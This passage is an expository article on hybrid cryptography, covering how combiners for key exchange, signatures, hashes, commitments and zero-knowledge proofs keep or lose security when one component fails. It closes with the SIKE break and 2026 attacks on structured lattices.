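Barbosa and colleagues prove each half of the guarantee separately. If X25519 is sound, X-Wing is secure against attackers without quantum computers, provided that SHA3-256 behaves like a random oracle. If ML-KEM is sound, X-Wing is secure against attackers who have a quantum computer but exchange ordinary messages with the receiver. The second proof assumes nothing about X25519 and requires only that SHA3-256 is a PRF, so it doesn't have to account for attackers who query a random oracle in superposition.

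The ML-KEM ciphertext can be left out because ML-KEM has ciphertext second-preimage resistance. This means that an attacker who has a ciphertext, its key and even the receiver's private key can't find another ciphertext that produces the same key. The attack on XOR requires such a second ciphertext.

ML-KEM has this property because the receiver re-encrypts *m* and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. Encrypting the same *m* always gives the same ciphertext, so if two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same *m*, at most one passes. When a ciphertext fails, the receiver outputs a key computed by hashing a secret value together with that ciphertext. An attacker can then succeed only if two different hash inputs happen to produce the same key, which has probability at most (*q* + 2)/2²⁵⁶ for an attacker who makes *q* hash computations. This argument doesn't rely on lattice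 problems being hard, so it would hold even if ML-KEM's mathematics were completely broken.

X25519 lacks the property, as the ignored top bit shows, and this is why *c*₂ has to stay in the formula.

Leaving out the ML-KEM ciphertext shortens the hash input from 1,222 bytes to 134. In the benchmarks by Barbosa and colleagues, this made encapsulation about 8 per cent faster and decapsulation about 9 per cent, a difference of roughly three microseconds each on their 3.5 GHz processor. Hashing everything therefore adds little time, and a designer who isn't sure whether a KEM is second-preimage resistant can do so. After a late break, anyone who replaced ML-KEM in X-Wing with another KEM would have to check that the new one is also second-preimage resistant, or include its ciphertext in the hash.

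### What TLS gets from its transcript

TLS feeds the two secrets into HKDF without either ciphertext. On its own, this construction is the weak combiner H(*k*₁ ‖ *k*₂), but it is safe in TLS because the next step in the key schedule adds a hash of the handshake so far, including both public keys and both ciphertexts.

Suppose an attacker flips the top bit of the server's X25519 value on its way to the client. The client and the server still compute the same two secrets, and therefore the same Handshake Secret. But the client hashes the altered message while the server hashes the original, so they derive different traffic keys. The client can't decrypt the server's next message and ends the connection. Even if the attacker learned the client's traffic keys, those keys would not reveal the server's.

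HPKE, a standard for encrypting a message to someone's public key, has no such handshake to hash. For a time, two different hybrids shared the name X25519Kyber768Draft00. According to Barbosa and colleagues, the HPKE version hashed the ciphertext when deriving the key, while the TLS version relied on the transcript hash to cover it. A developer who picked the TLS version for an application without a transcript would have lost the protection against altered ciphertexts.

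Researchers have also used software to check the TLS design. In *Analysis of Hybrid Key Exchange and Standalone ML-KEM in TLS 1.3*, Sardar (2026) states the goal that TLS should stay secure unless the attacker has both the X25519 secret and the ML-KEM secret. One proof, for a draft of the hybrid standard, uses CryptoVerif, which works with the same kind of step-by-step argument as the proofs above. Nadim Kobeissi's analysis uses ProVerif, which treats the cryptographic operations as ideal and searches for ways to misuse the messages. He also found that an attacker has to defeat both components.

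These results apply to the specification, but a program can depart from it. Sardar says implementers should test that a program does not continue with one component after the two sides have agreed on a hybrid, accept components from two different handshakes, or derive keys for application data before it has validated both shares. The connection might appear to work normally despite any of these errors.

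### Encrypting with one cipher after another

The idea of combining schemes is older than public-key cryptography. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon discussed encrypting a message more than once. In a cascade, the sender encrypts the message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with another. The two keys have to be independent, because otherwise the second encryption could undo the first. Many ciphers XOR the message with a stream of key-dependent bits, and applying the same stream twice gives back the original message.

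Giacon and colleagues summarise Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich's 1985 analysis as showing that a cascade is at least as secure as its weakest link. People who encrypt twice usually hope that the cascade is as secure as its strongest link. In *Cascade Ciphers* (1993), Ueli Maurer and James Massey showed that this is true in general only if the attacker can't exploit knowledge of which messages are likely. Without that restriction, they could guarantee only that a cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher.

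A cascade is at least as hard to break as its first cipher because an attacker can always add the second layer. Given a ciphertext from the first cipher alone, the attacker encrypts it with the second cipher under a key of their own and applies whatever method breaks the cascade. This doesn't work for the second cipher, because its input in a cascade is the first cipher's output instead of an ordinary message. For example, the second cipher might hide English text well but leave certain strange strings unencrypted. A bad first cipher could turn every English message into one of those strings, and the cascade would then expose messages that the second cipher alone would have protected.

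Modern definitions largely remove this problem by requiring a cipher to protect any message, including one that the attacker has chosen. Herzberg proved that under such a definition a cascade is secure if either cipher is, in either order. He also showed that the guarantee fails for IND-CCA2. If the outer cipher is broken, an attacker may be able to change the outer ciphertext without changing the inner one, and then ask the receiver to decrypt the result. The XOR combiner has the same weakness. The cascade remains robust under a slightly weaker definition, which doesn't count producing another ciphertext for the same message as a break.

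### How likely are both halves to fail?

Even a perfect combiner fails when both components are broken. The usual estimate of that risk treats the two breaks as independent. Sardar records discussions of the TLS standard in which some participants argued that if one scheme has probability *p* of being broken over some period and the other has probability *q*, the probability of losing both is *pq*. Others replied that real cryptography is more complicated, and that the probability could be as high as *q* or lower than *pq*.

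Suppose, using invented numbers, that one component has a 5 per cent chance of breaking over the period and the other has a 10 per cent chance. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both break is 0.5 per cent. Adding a 1 per cent chance of a common cause that breaks both raises the total to 1% + 99% × 0.5%, or about 1.5 per cent, so the common cause accounts for two thirds of the risk.

| Chance of a common cause | Better component alone fails | Both components fail | Reduction in risk from the hybrid |
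|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 8.5 times |
| 1% | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4 times |
| 3% | 7.9% | 3.5% | 2.3 times |

The hybrid is safer than its stronger component in every row, but no hybrid can reduce the risk below the chance of the common cause. With a 1 per cent common cause, adding a third scheme with an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking would lower the total only from 1.5 to 1.05 per cent. Halving the chance of the common cause would do slightly better, lowering the total to 1.0 per cent. Looking for shared weaknesses may therefore be more useful than adding another algorithm.

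A single mathematical advance can break both halves of a combined scheme. Harnik and colleagues gave the example of combining schemes based on factoring with schemes based on discrete logarithms, so that the result would be secure if either problem is hard. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would solve both problems, even though they look independent. Pairing X25519 with ML-KEM avoids that particular risk, because Shor's algorithm isn't known to break lattice schemes such as ML-KEM.

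Faster research can also link the two risks, even if no single discovery affects both schemes. Suppose progress in codebreaking is equally likely to be slow or fast. In the slow case the two schemes have a 2 and a 4 per cent chance of being broken, and in the fast case 8 and 16 per cent. The averages are still 5 and 10 per cent, but the chance of losing both is now 0.68 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent. AI makes this concern more than hypothetical, because researchers can use the same model to attack both elliptic curves and lattices.

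Both halves can also fail together for reasons outside the mathematics. In X25519MLKEM768, the server normally draws both its X25519 secret *b* and the ML-KEM value *m* from one random number generator. An attacker who can predict the generator's output can compute both shared secrets without breaking either algorithm. ML-KEM also gives an attacker a way to study the generator because, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain, the client recovers *m* exactly when it decrypts the ciphertext. An attacker could connect as an ordinary client, collect values of *m*, and try to work out the internal state of a weak generator. If successful, the attacker could predict the secrets the server uses with other clients. The original Kyber design made this attack harder by hashing *m* before using it. NIST removed that step because its standard already requires an approved generator. Implementers who want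 extra protection can use a published method that mixes a device's long-term private key into its random numbers.

A bug in a shared software library can also make both components fail. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, let attackers read parts of a server's memory. A similar bug today could expose both secrets of a hybrid, or the session keys derived from them. Taking the two components from different libraries protects against a mistake in one algorithm's code. Harnik and colleagues mention combining software from several sources as one use of robust combiners. Separate libraries do much less against a memory leak, because both usually run inside the same program.

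If one team writes both components and the code that joins them, a single misunderstanding or dishonest employee could affect all three. Separate teams and outside reviewers make this less likely, but a mistake in the code that combines the two secrets into one key can still undo the protection of both components.

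## Can signatures, commitments and proofs be doubled up in the same way?

As in a key exchange, the two parties to a signature are defending against the same outsider, in this case a forger. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs instead protect each party from the other. In a commitment, binding protects the receiver from a dishonest committer, and hiding protects the committer from a curious receiver. These tools are harder to combine, because adding a second scheme can protect one party against a break in the first but expose the other party to a break in either.

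### Requiring two valid signatures

In a hybrid signature, the signer signs the message with two schemes and attaches both signatures. The verifier accepts the message only if both are valid. Herzberg showed that this rule is a robust combiner, which means that forgery stays infeasible as long as at least one of the schemes is secure.

The proof follows the same pattern as the one for XORed keys. Suppose an attacker can forge hybrid signatures, and a researcher wants to use this to break scheme 2. The researcher generates a key pair for scheme 1 and gives the attacker its public key, along with the scheme 2 public key under attack. Whenever the attacker asks for a signature on a message, the researcher makes the scheme 1 signature and gets the scheme 2 signature from the real signer. The attacker eventually produces valid signatures under both schemes on a message that the signer never signed,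 so the scheme 2 signature is a forgery. The same argument works for scheme 1.

Breaking a signature scheme doesn't endanger old traffic as breaking a key exchange does, but there are still reasons to start doubling up signatures early. In *Hybrid Signature Spectrums*, an IETF guide for designers, Bindel, Hale and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to break 2,048-bit RSA years before the public finds out. Root certificates, on which other certificates depend, are often valid for about 20 years. The newer schemes also have a poor record. By 2023, researchers had published attacks on 48 per cent of the proposals in the first round of NIST's post-quantum competition, and on 36 per cent of those that NIST chose for the second round.

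The older scheme in a hybrid signature adds little to ML-DSA's 2,420 bytes. Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme, adds 64 bytes, and 2,048-bit RSA adds 256.

Some signature schemes have strong unforgeability, which means an attacker can't make a different valid signature even on a message the signer did sign. A hybrid can lose this property. If an attacker can forge Ed25519 but not ML-DSA, they can take a genuine hybrid signature, replace the Ed25519 half with a new one, and keep the ML-DSA half. The message is still authentic, but it now has a second valid signature, so a database that identifies records by their signatures could count one record twice. An IETF working group that is writing hybrid signature rules for two common data formats, JOSE and COSE, added a warning that its scheme lacks strong unforgeability against quantum attackers.

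### Stripping one signature away

The hybrid guarantee holds only if the verifier requires both signatures to be valid. During a transition, some equipment will support only RSA, and its operators may want it to check the RSA signature and ignore the rest. Bindel and colleagues point out that a verifier can't provide both this backward compatibility and the hybrid guarantee. The same signed update may therefore be protected by both schemes on a new device but only by RSA on an old one.

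In a stripping attack, an attacker with a quantum computer could take an update signed with both RSA and ML-DSA, delete the ML-DSA signature, alter the update and forge a new RSA signature. A device that accepts RSA alone would install the altered update, so the attacker doesn't need to break ML-DSA.

A verifier that accepts either signature is less safe than one that uses the better scheme alone, because the attacker can choose which scheme to attack. With the same independent 5 and 10 per cent chances of a break as before, the chance that forgery becomes possible is 0.5 per cent if the verifier requires both signatures and 14.5 per cent if it accepts either.

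Stripping can enable an attack even when neither scheme is broken. Half of a genuine hybrid signature may be a valid ordinary signature, which an attacker can present to another system that trusts the same key. The intended recipient can't prevent this by checking both halves, because the attacker sends the message to the other system instead.

Stored records have a similar problem. If an old record has a valid RSA signature but no ML-DSA signature, an auditor can't tell whether the signer used only RSA or someone later broke RSA and forged the record. The auditor can reject it safely only if they know that the signer always used both schemes at the time.

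A label can help reveal stripping. Before signing, the signer labels the message as requiring two signatures. If someone removes one, a verifier that checks the label will reject the message. Bindel and colleagues call this weak non-separability, because the remaining signature is still valid and the protection depends on the verifier checking the label. It also fails against an attacker who can forge the remaining signature, since they can sign a copy of the message without the label.

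Under strong non-separability, neither half of a genuine hybrid signature is valid alone. One way to achieve it uses the structure that ML-DSA shares with several other schemes. The signer first computes a value *w* from fresh randomness, then hashes *w* with the message to get a challenge, and finally uses the private key to compute a response to that challenge. A fused hybrid computes one challenge from both schemes' values:

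c = Hash(*w*₁ ‖ *w*₂ ‖ digest of the message)

Both responses answer this challenge, *c*. Someone who removes either half can no longer show where *c* came from, so the other half fails too. Some designs also prevent the verifier from completing one check before the other. This helps against an attacker who tries to make a chip skip a check by disturbing its operation, for example by briefly changing its voltage.

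Fusing signatures requires changes inside the components, so a supplier may need new certification for code that regulators had already approved. Attaching two separate signatures avoids this, and NIST's guidance allows it in certified products if at least one signature comes from an approved and properly implemented scheme.

### The composite signature standard

*Composite Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Algorithm (ML-DSA) for use in X.509* (Ounsworth, Gray and colleagues, 2026) pairs ML-DSA with an older scheme and treats the pair as a single algorithm for use in X.509, the usual format for certificates. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, accepted the document as a Proposed Standard on 22 April (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2026), and has also approved a companion document for signed messages.

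Composite ML-DSA puts both public keys into one key and both signatures into one signature, with a new algorithm number. Both signatures also cover a label that identifies the pairing. Software that doesn't recognise the algorithm number rejects the signature instead of checking the half it supports, so an operator has to upgrade every verifier before relying on composite certificates, or keep a separate certificate for old equipment.

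A signer could still undermine the design by using the RSA half of a composite key as an ordinary RSA key elsewhere, and the standard forbids this. Bindel and colleagues stress that the ban is a policy, not a cryptographic guarantee, so it works only if everyone who handles the keys follows it. A follow-up IETF draft proposes computing an extra value from the composite key to prevent key reuse and forgeries across different composite keys.

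Every certificate in the chain also needs a hybrid signature, or at least a signature from a scheme that is still sound. If a certificate authority signs the certificate for a composite key with plain RSA, an attacker who can forge RSA signatures can issue a false certificate containing their own composite key. They can then sign with both of its component keys, and the verifier will accept the result.

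The IETF's *Composite ML-DSA for use in X.509 Public Key Infrastructure* (2026) lists 18 pairings, eight with RSA and ten with elliptic-curve schemes. Many members of the working group wanted fewer, but every pairing had supporters. The long list makes it easier to comply with different national rules and work with existing equipment. It also gives developers more code to write and test, and a verifier that supports only some of the pairings will reject valid signatures made with the others.

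The two signatures can also fail together, because they depend on the same hash. According to the IETF's *Composite ML-DSA CMS* (2026), composite ML-DSA works only in a "pre-hash" mode, in which the message is hashed first and both components sign the digest. Fourteen of the 18 pairings use SHA-512. If an attacker found two documents with the same digest and persuaded someone to sign one of them, both signatures would also be valid for the other. SHA-512 is a conservative choice, and finding a collision by brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. This is therefore a much smaller risk than a break in RSA, but adding more signature schemes would not reduce it.

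### Two digests of the same data

Publishing two digests, F(*M*) ‖ G(*M*), where F and G are different hash functions, reduces the dependence on a single function. A collision then requires two messages that have the same digest under both F and G. If either function is collision resistant, nobody can find such a pair. Early versions of TLS combined MD5 and SHA-1 in the hope of remaining secure if one failed.

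Joux's *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* showed in 2004 that finding a collision in two combined 256-bit digests can take far fewer than the about 2²⁵⁶ attempts expected for a 512-bit value. The attack applies when at least one of the hash functions is iterated, as SHA-256 is, meaning that it processes a message block by block and carries a fixed-size internal state from each block to the next.

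The attack on two 256-bit functions, with F iterated, goes as follows:

1. From F's starting state, find two different blocks that lead to the same next state. This takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts.
2. From that state, find another two blocks that lead to a common state. There are now four two-block messages with the same F digest, because either choice for the first block works with either choice for the second.
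3. Repeat until there are 128 pairs of blocks. Choosing one block from each pair gives 2¹²⁸ messages, all with the same F digest.
4. Compute G for these messages. With 2¹²⁸ messages and a 256-bit digest, two of them will probably have the same G digest, and they already agree under F.

The first three steps take about 128 × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹³⁵ attempts, and the last adds relatively little if G is also iterated. The second digest therefore makes a collision only about 128 times harder to find, rather than the 2¹²⁸ times that might be expected.

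Joux showed that the attack works even if G is a perfect random function, with no iterated structure or relation to F, so choosing two very different designs does not restore the missing strength. The attack requires F to have a small internal state. SHA3-256 has a much larger state than its digest, which makes step 1 require too much computation, but pairing it with SHA-256 doesn't help because the attacker can use SHA-256 as F.

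Using more functions adds little security. For three *n*-bit iterated functions, the attack takes on the order of *n*² × 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or about 2¹⁴⁴ when *n* is 256. Joux also adapted the method to find a message that matches a given pair of digests, which takes about 2²⁵⁷ attempts for two 256-bit functions instead of 2⁵¹². Hoch and Shamir's *Breaking the ICE* extends the collision result to functions that read each block several times.

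A hybrid still serves its purpose. Harnik and colleagues note that two digests together are guaranteed to be as secure as whichever function remains sound, and that Joux's result shows only that they are not much more secure than that. If F fails completely, G still provides its full 128 bits of collision resistance. For someone who only wants a larger margin, one function with a larger state and a longer digest, such as SHA-512, is a better choice.

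The outcome is less clear when both functions have weaknesses. An attack on F and an attack on G may each need messages of a special form, and there may be no message that suits both. Joux left open whether such attacks can be combined in general, and advised designers to assume that the pair is "essentially as secure as the best" of the two.

Publishing two digests of a secret can also reveal more than publishing one. Suppose the secret comes from a fairly small set, and a flaw in F lets an attacker recover it from the F digest. The attacker then needs the G digest only to confirm the result. Joux observes that the pair in this case conceals its input no better than the weaker function does. Secrecy therefore requires both functions to be sound, whereas collision resistance requires only one. Harnik and colleagues avoid the problem for one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard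 to reverse, by giving each function its own independent input. That works when the inputs are random, but a committer has to commit to one particular message.

### Committing to the same message twice

Suppose a bidder in an auction where bids are single digits wants to commit to a bid of 7 and has two commitment schemes, A and B. The bidder can commit to 7 under each scheme and publish both commitments. When the bidder opens both, the auctioneer checks that each contains a 7.

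If A stops being binding, the bidder can open the commitment under A as a 3. The commitment under B still opens only as a 7, so the auctioneer sees two different digits and rejects the bid. But if A stops hiding its contents, anyone can read the 7, even if B still hides it.

Alternatively, the bidder can split the bid into two random shares. The bidder picks a random digit, say 4, and works out what to add to get 7, which is 3. The addition drops any tens, so shares of 9 and 8 would also make 7. The bidder then commits to 4 under A and to 3 under B.

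If A reveals its contents, a rival learns that one share is 4. The other share is still hidden and could be any digit, so the bid could still be any digit. But if A stops being binding, the bidder can open the first share as an 8. With the 3 under B, this changes the bid to 1. The bidder can change the bid to any digit this way without breaking B.

| | Same bid under A and B | Random shares under A and B |
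|---|---|---|
| A reveals its contents | The rival reads the bid | The rival learns a random digit |
| The bidder can change what A contains | The auctioneer sees a mismatch | The bidder can change the bid |

Herzberg proved the same trade-off for two general ways of combining commitment schemes A and B. Copying, in which the committer commits to the same message under each scheme, is binding if either scheme is binding. A cascade, in which the committer commits to the message under A and then commits to the result under B, is hiding if either scheme is hiding. Neither method protects both properties in this way.

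### Keeping a commitment both binding and hiding

Herzberg also constructed combiners that keep both properties by composing a cascade with copying, and describes them as simple, efficient and practical. The idea is easiest to see with random shares and three schemes, A, B and C, any one of which may fail. The bidder splits the 7 three times, with fresh random digits each time:

| Pair of schemes | Shares | Sum without the tens |
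|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 3 | 7 |
| B and C | 9 and 8 | 7 |
| A and C | 2 and 5 | 7 |

The auctioneer will later accept the bid only if all three pairs give the same digit. Suppose A fails completely. A rival can read the 4 and the 2, but these are random digits, and B and C still hide their partners. The bidder can change the 4 and the 2, but the pair under B and C still gives 7, so any change causes a mismatch. The result is the same if B or C fails instead.

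This requires six commitments instead of one, and six openings later. That overhead is acceptable when a commitment is a few dozen bytes. Finding three schemes, two of which must remain sound, is harder.

Harnik and colleagues considered the more demanding case of two schemes, only one of which is sound. They knew of one combiner for it, which derives a one-way function from each scheme and joins the two functions. It then uses the joint function to build a generator of random-looking bits, and uses that generator to build a new commitment scheme. The new scheme is binding and hiding if either original scheme was sound, but they call it "highly inefficient", and its main value is to show that such a combiner exists.

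A designer who can choose the schemes has a more efficient option. Some commitments hide their contents even from someone with unlimited computing power, so no late break can expose the data. Pedersen commitments, which usually use elliptic curves, are a common example, and some hash-based commitments come very close to this property. If the committer commits to the same message under two such schemes, hiding doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, and binding holds if either scheme is binding. Harnik and colleagues make a similar point about oblivious transfer, where candidate protocols are easy to combine if they protect one party unconditionally.

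Conversely, with two unconditionally binding schemes, the committer can use random shares, and the contents stay hidden if either scheme hides them. The better arrangement depends on how long each property has to last. Copying under unconditionally hiding schemes suits data that must stay secret for decades. Unconditional binding is more useful if the committer will publish the data within a week but might gain a lot by changing it.

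### Combining two zero-knowledge proofs

A verifier can require a zero-knowledge proof from each of two systems. A dishonest prover then has to produce a false proof in both, so the combination is sound if either system is. But both proofs use the same secret, so it stays hidden only if neither system leaks it.

If the verifier accepts a proof from either system, the prover needs to send only one, so a flaw that leaks secrets in the other system cannot harm that prover. This helps a prover who knows of a flaw and can avoid the system that has it, but it does not protect against an unknown flaw in the system the prover chooses. The verifier is worse off, because a dishonest prover can choose whichever system is unsound.

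A nested proof gives the prover better protection. The prover makes a proof under system A but doesn't send it, then uses system B to prove that they have a valid proof under A, and sends only this outer proof. If B leaks, it can reveal no more than the inner proof, which reveals nothing if A hides its secrets. If A leaks, B still conceals the inner proof. The prover's secret therefore stays hidden unless both systems leak. But the verifier needs both systems to be sound, because a dishonest prover can use a weakness in A to make a false inner proof, or a weakness in B to pretend that an inner proof exists. A cascade of commitments has the same trade-off.

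Two proofs also have to be about the same thing. Suppose a company proves that a number it has committed to is below a legal limit. If each proof system uses its own commitment, the company could commit to the true number in one and a smaller number in the other. The second proof would be valid but irrelevant, so only the first system would prevent cheating. The verifier would need further evidence that the two commitments contain the same number. If both proofs refer to one commitment, that evidence is unnecessary, but some of the redundancy is lost, because a company that could change the contents of that commitment could give two valid proofs about a false number.

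Two proof systems can also fail together if both use the same method to make proofs that anyone can check later. In many proof systems, the verifier sends the prover random challenges and checks the answers. Designers usually make such a proof checkable by others with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which replaces the verifier's challenges with the output of a hash function. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this can fail for a standard proof system. The interactive version is sound, but after the transformation a dishonest prover can produce an accepted proof of a false statement, whichever hash function the designer chooses. The result concerns proofs about computations that the attacker helps to choose, so it does not break signatures such as ML-DSA, which use the same transformation for a fixed purpose.

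Two proof systems with different mathematics may both depend on this transformation, and requiring both proofs would then offer less protection than it appears to. A verifier who can interact with the prover can avoid this risk by sending genuinely random challenges, but the record of their exchange won't convince anyone else, because the two could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

### Which property each rule keeps

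These results assume that the components don't share a cause of failure and that the verifier follows the stated rule.

| Tool | Combination rule | Property kept if one component fails | Property weakened or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Require both | Unforgeability | Strong unforgeability needs both; old verifiers need upgrades |
| Signatures | Accept either | Old verifiers keep working | Unforgeability needs both |
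| Hashes | Publish both digests | Collision resistance | Secrecy of the input needs both |
| Commitments | Commit to the same message twice | Binding | Hiding needs both |
| Commitments | Commit to random shares, or use a cascade | Hiding | Binding needs both |
| Commitments | Share the message across each pair of three schemes | Binding and hiding | Six commitments, and two of the three schemes must be sound |
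| Zero-knowledge proofs | Require both | Soundness | Secrecy needs both |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Accept either, with the prover sending one | Secrecy, if the prover avoids the flawed system | Soundness needs both |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nest one proof inside the other | Secrecy | Soundness needs both |

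## What happened to hybrid systems when a component was weakened?

Since 2022, three findings have cast doubt on schemes that real hybrids use. They differ greatly in how much an attacker could do with them.

| | SIKE, July 2022 | Structured lattices, November 2026 | Undisclosed weaknesses, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers found | A way to recover private keys in about an hour on one processor core | A quantum attack that scales far better than expected but is hopelessly slow against real keys | Weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, probably 256-bit elliptic curves |
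| Who was exposed | Anyone who relied on SIKE alone | Nobody at present | Unknown, but possibly anyone whose non-hybrid traffic an attacker has recorded |
| What the other component protects | X25519 kept the contents of test traffic secret | X25519 would stop an ordinary attack on ML-KEM, but not a quantum one | ML-KEM keeps hybrid sessions secret |

### SIKE and the 2019 browser test

In a 2019 experiment, Google and Cloudflare gave some Chrome users X25519 paired with SIKEp434, the smallest version of SIKE, and others X25519 paired with a lattice scheme from the NTRU family. SIKE had the smaller public key, at 330 bytes against 1,138, but it took much longer to compute. The two companies found that the lattice scheme gave faster handshakes on most connections. Speed was therefore a reason to prefer lattice schemes on the web three years before anyone knew that SIKE was insecure.

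SIKE and X25519 both use elliptic curves, but in different ways. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another. A SIKE private key describes a long chain of small isogenies from a public starting curve to a public end curve. In SIKEp434, the receiver's chain has 137 steps with about three choices at each, so there are roughly 2²¹⁷ possible chains. To reach the same secret, each party must also publish where its chain sends two particular points.

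Castryck and Decru's attack uses those extra points. The attacker guesses the first few steps of the chain and uses the points to construct a map between two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. By Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem, the result splits into two elliptic curves if the guess is right, which almost never happens if the guess is wrong. The attacker can so confirm each part of the chain before guessing the next, and needs a few hundred tests instead of 2²¹⁷. The attack does not apply to X25519, because its users publish no such points.

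The first full run of the attack on SIKEp434 took about 62 minutes on one core of an Intel Xeon server processor. Faster code soon followed, and Castryck and Decru reported a time of about ten minutes in their published paper.

Suppose someone recorded the test traffic in 2019 and kept it. From July 2022, they could take the SIKE public key from each ClientHello, recover the private key and compute SIKE's half of the session secret. Every connection had its own key, but 1,000 cores, each taking 62 minutes per key, could process about 23,000 connections a day. The eavesdropper still could not read any web pages, because the traffic keys also depended on the X25519 secret. They could see only what anyone watching in 2019 could have seen, such as the name of the website, the addresses of the two computers, and the size and timing of their messages. If Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE alone,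 the eavesdropper could have read the contents too.

The users lost the protection against quantum computers that SIKE was meant to provide. Since 2022, only X25519 has kept recordings of their traffic secret. If the warnings of December 2026 turn out to concern X25519, the SIKE test will be a real example of a hybrid that lost both components, about four years apart.

### Did the SIKE break make hybrids popular?

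The dates suggest that the SIKE break had little to do with the spread of hybrid systems. When Google announced its first hybrid test in 2016, it explained that the post-quantum algorithm might prove breakable even with ordinary computers, in which case the elliptic curve would still protect users. Almost exactly this happened to SIKE six years later. OpenSSH made a hybrid its default three months before the break.

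Adoption of post-quantum key exchange remained slow after the SIKE attack. At the start of 2024, 18 months later, only about 2 per cent of Cloudflare's TLS 1.3 connections used it. Usage rose quickly after Chrome switched on a hybrid by default that April. NIST's selection of Kyber, announced in the same month as the attack, probably did more for adoption than the attack did, because it gave browser makers and server operators one algorithm to agree on.

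After SIKE was broken in July 2022, it was much harder for a designer who wanted to use a post-quantum scheme alone to argue that the scheme's sudden and total collapse was a remote possibility.

### The quantum attack on structured lattices

ML-KEM's security depends on the difficulty of finding *s* from *t = As + e*, a problem called learning with errors (LWE). In the structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, the entries of *A*, *s* and *e* are polynomials instead of single numbers. The degree *n* is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank *k* is the number of polynomials in the secret. The three sizes of ML-KEM all have degree 256 and have ranks 2, 3 and 4. X25519MLKEM768 uses rank 3.

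Anthropic's algorithm, published on 30 November 2026, attacks some of these problems over the family of polynomial rings that ML-KEM uses. Leaving out minor factors, the Cryptography Incident Review Group gives its running time as:

*n*^(poly(*k*) × log *n*)

Here poly(*k*) is a polynomial in the rank. If the rank is fixed, the time is *n*^O(log *n*), or quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers expected.

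Suppose an exponential attack and a quasi-polynomial attack both need 2¹⁰⁰ operations at degree 256. That figure is invented, but the growth in operations as the degree increases follows from the formulas.

| Degree *n* | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| 512 | 2²⁰⁰ | 2¹²⁷ |
| 1,024 | 2⁴⁰⁰ | 2¹⁵⁶ |

A designer who raised the degree to get more security would gain much less than planned. The larger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep *n* at 256 and increase the rank, which is in the exponent of the new attack. If poly(*k*) were *k*², for example, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would multiply the exponent by four.

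Before Anthropic released the paper, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, attributed the attack's impracticality to large constants, which researchers often manage to reduce. After learning about the rank, he explained in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. He now thinks the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank.

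The Review Group used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. It concluded that, even under assumptions that favour the attacker, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest sizes, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. NIST designed ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, so an improved attack would have to lower the exponent by many hundreds before it mattered. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) puts the running time at longer than the life of the galaxy.

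The result is still bad news for structured lattices. According to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignore the algebraic structure of these lattices. Anthropic has now shown that the structure can help an attacker, at least at very large degrees. Tsai quotes a Reuters report that the finding lowered the company's "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

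Ryan also wants cryptographers to reassess FN-DSA, another NIST lattice signature scheme. It may need the closest attention because it gains security by raising the degree from 512 to 1,024, and the work required for the new attack grows slowly as the degree rises. The Review Group's estimate of that work covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The Review Group reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen their theoretical foundations. Aaronson recalls asking, when NIST chose its structured schemes, why it didn't accept larger keys in return for a problem with less structure to exploit. He never got an answer that fully satisfied him. The Review Group does not recommend waiting for a replacement, because a quantum computer could break the older public-key systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It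 advises using the highest security level that each application can support.

### The separate classical attacks

In a footnote, the Review Group mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The group names no paper, but *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), from nine days earlier, fits the description. It presents a derivation credited to ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart.

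The derivation builds on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis was that any method for deciding whether logical formulas of a certain simple kind have solutions must take exponential time in the worst case. Smart's method turns a lattice problem into a network of yes-or-no constraints and then applies a theorem from the new work. For a network of size *N*, this reduces the exponent from proportional to *N* to proportional to *N*/√log *N*. The reduction is small, since √log *N* is only 4 at *N* = 65,536 and doesn't reach 10 until *N* = 2¹⁰⁰.

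The basic version of the attack applies to secrets made of zeros and ones and a modulus that is a power of two. It doesn't cover ML-KEM, whose secrets take a wider range of small values and whose modulus is 3,329. Smart extends the method to other cases, but only under further assumptions, and presents it as a derivation for mathematicians to review, not as a practical attack.

A more basic obstacle is the algorithm behind the refutation. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version achieving OpenAI's main result tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to save any work. Smart likewise concludes that such cutoffs make it impossible to name a realistic size at which the lattice attack would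 overtake existing attacks.

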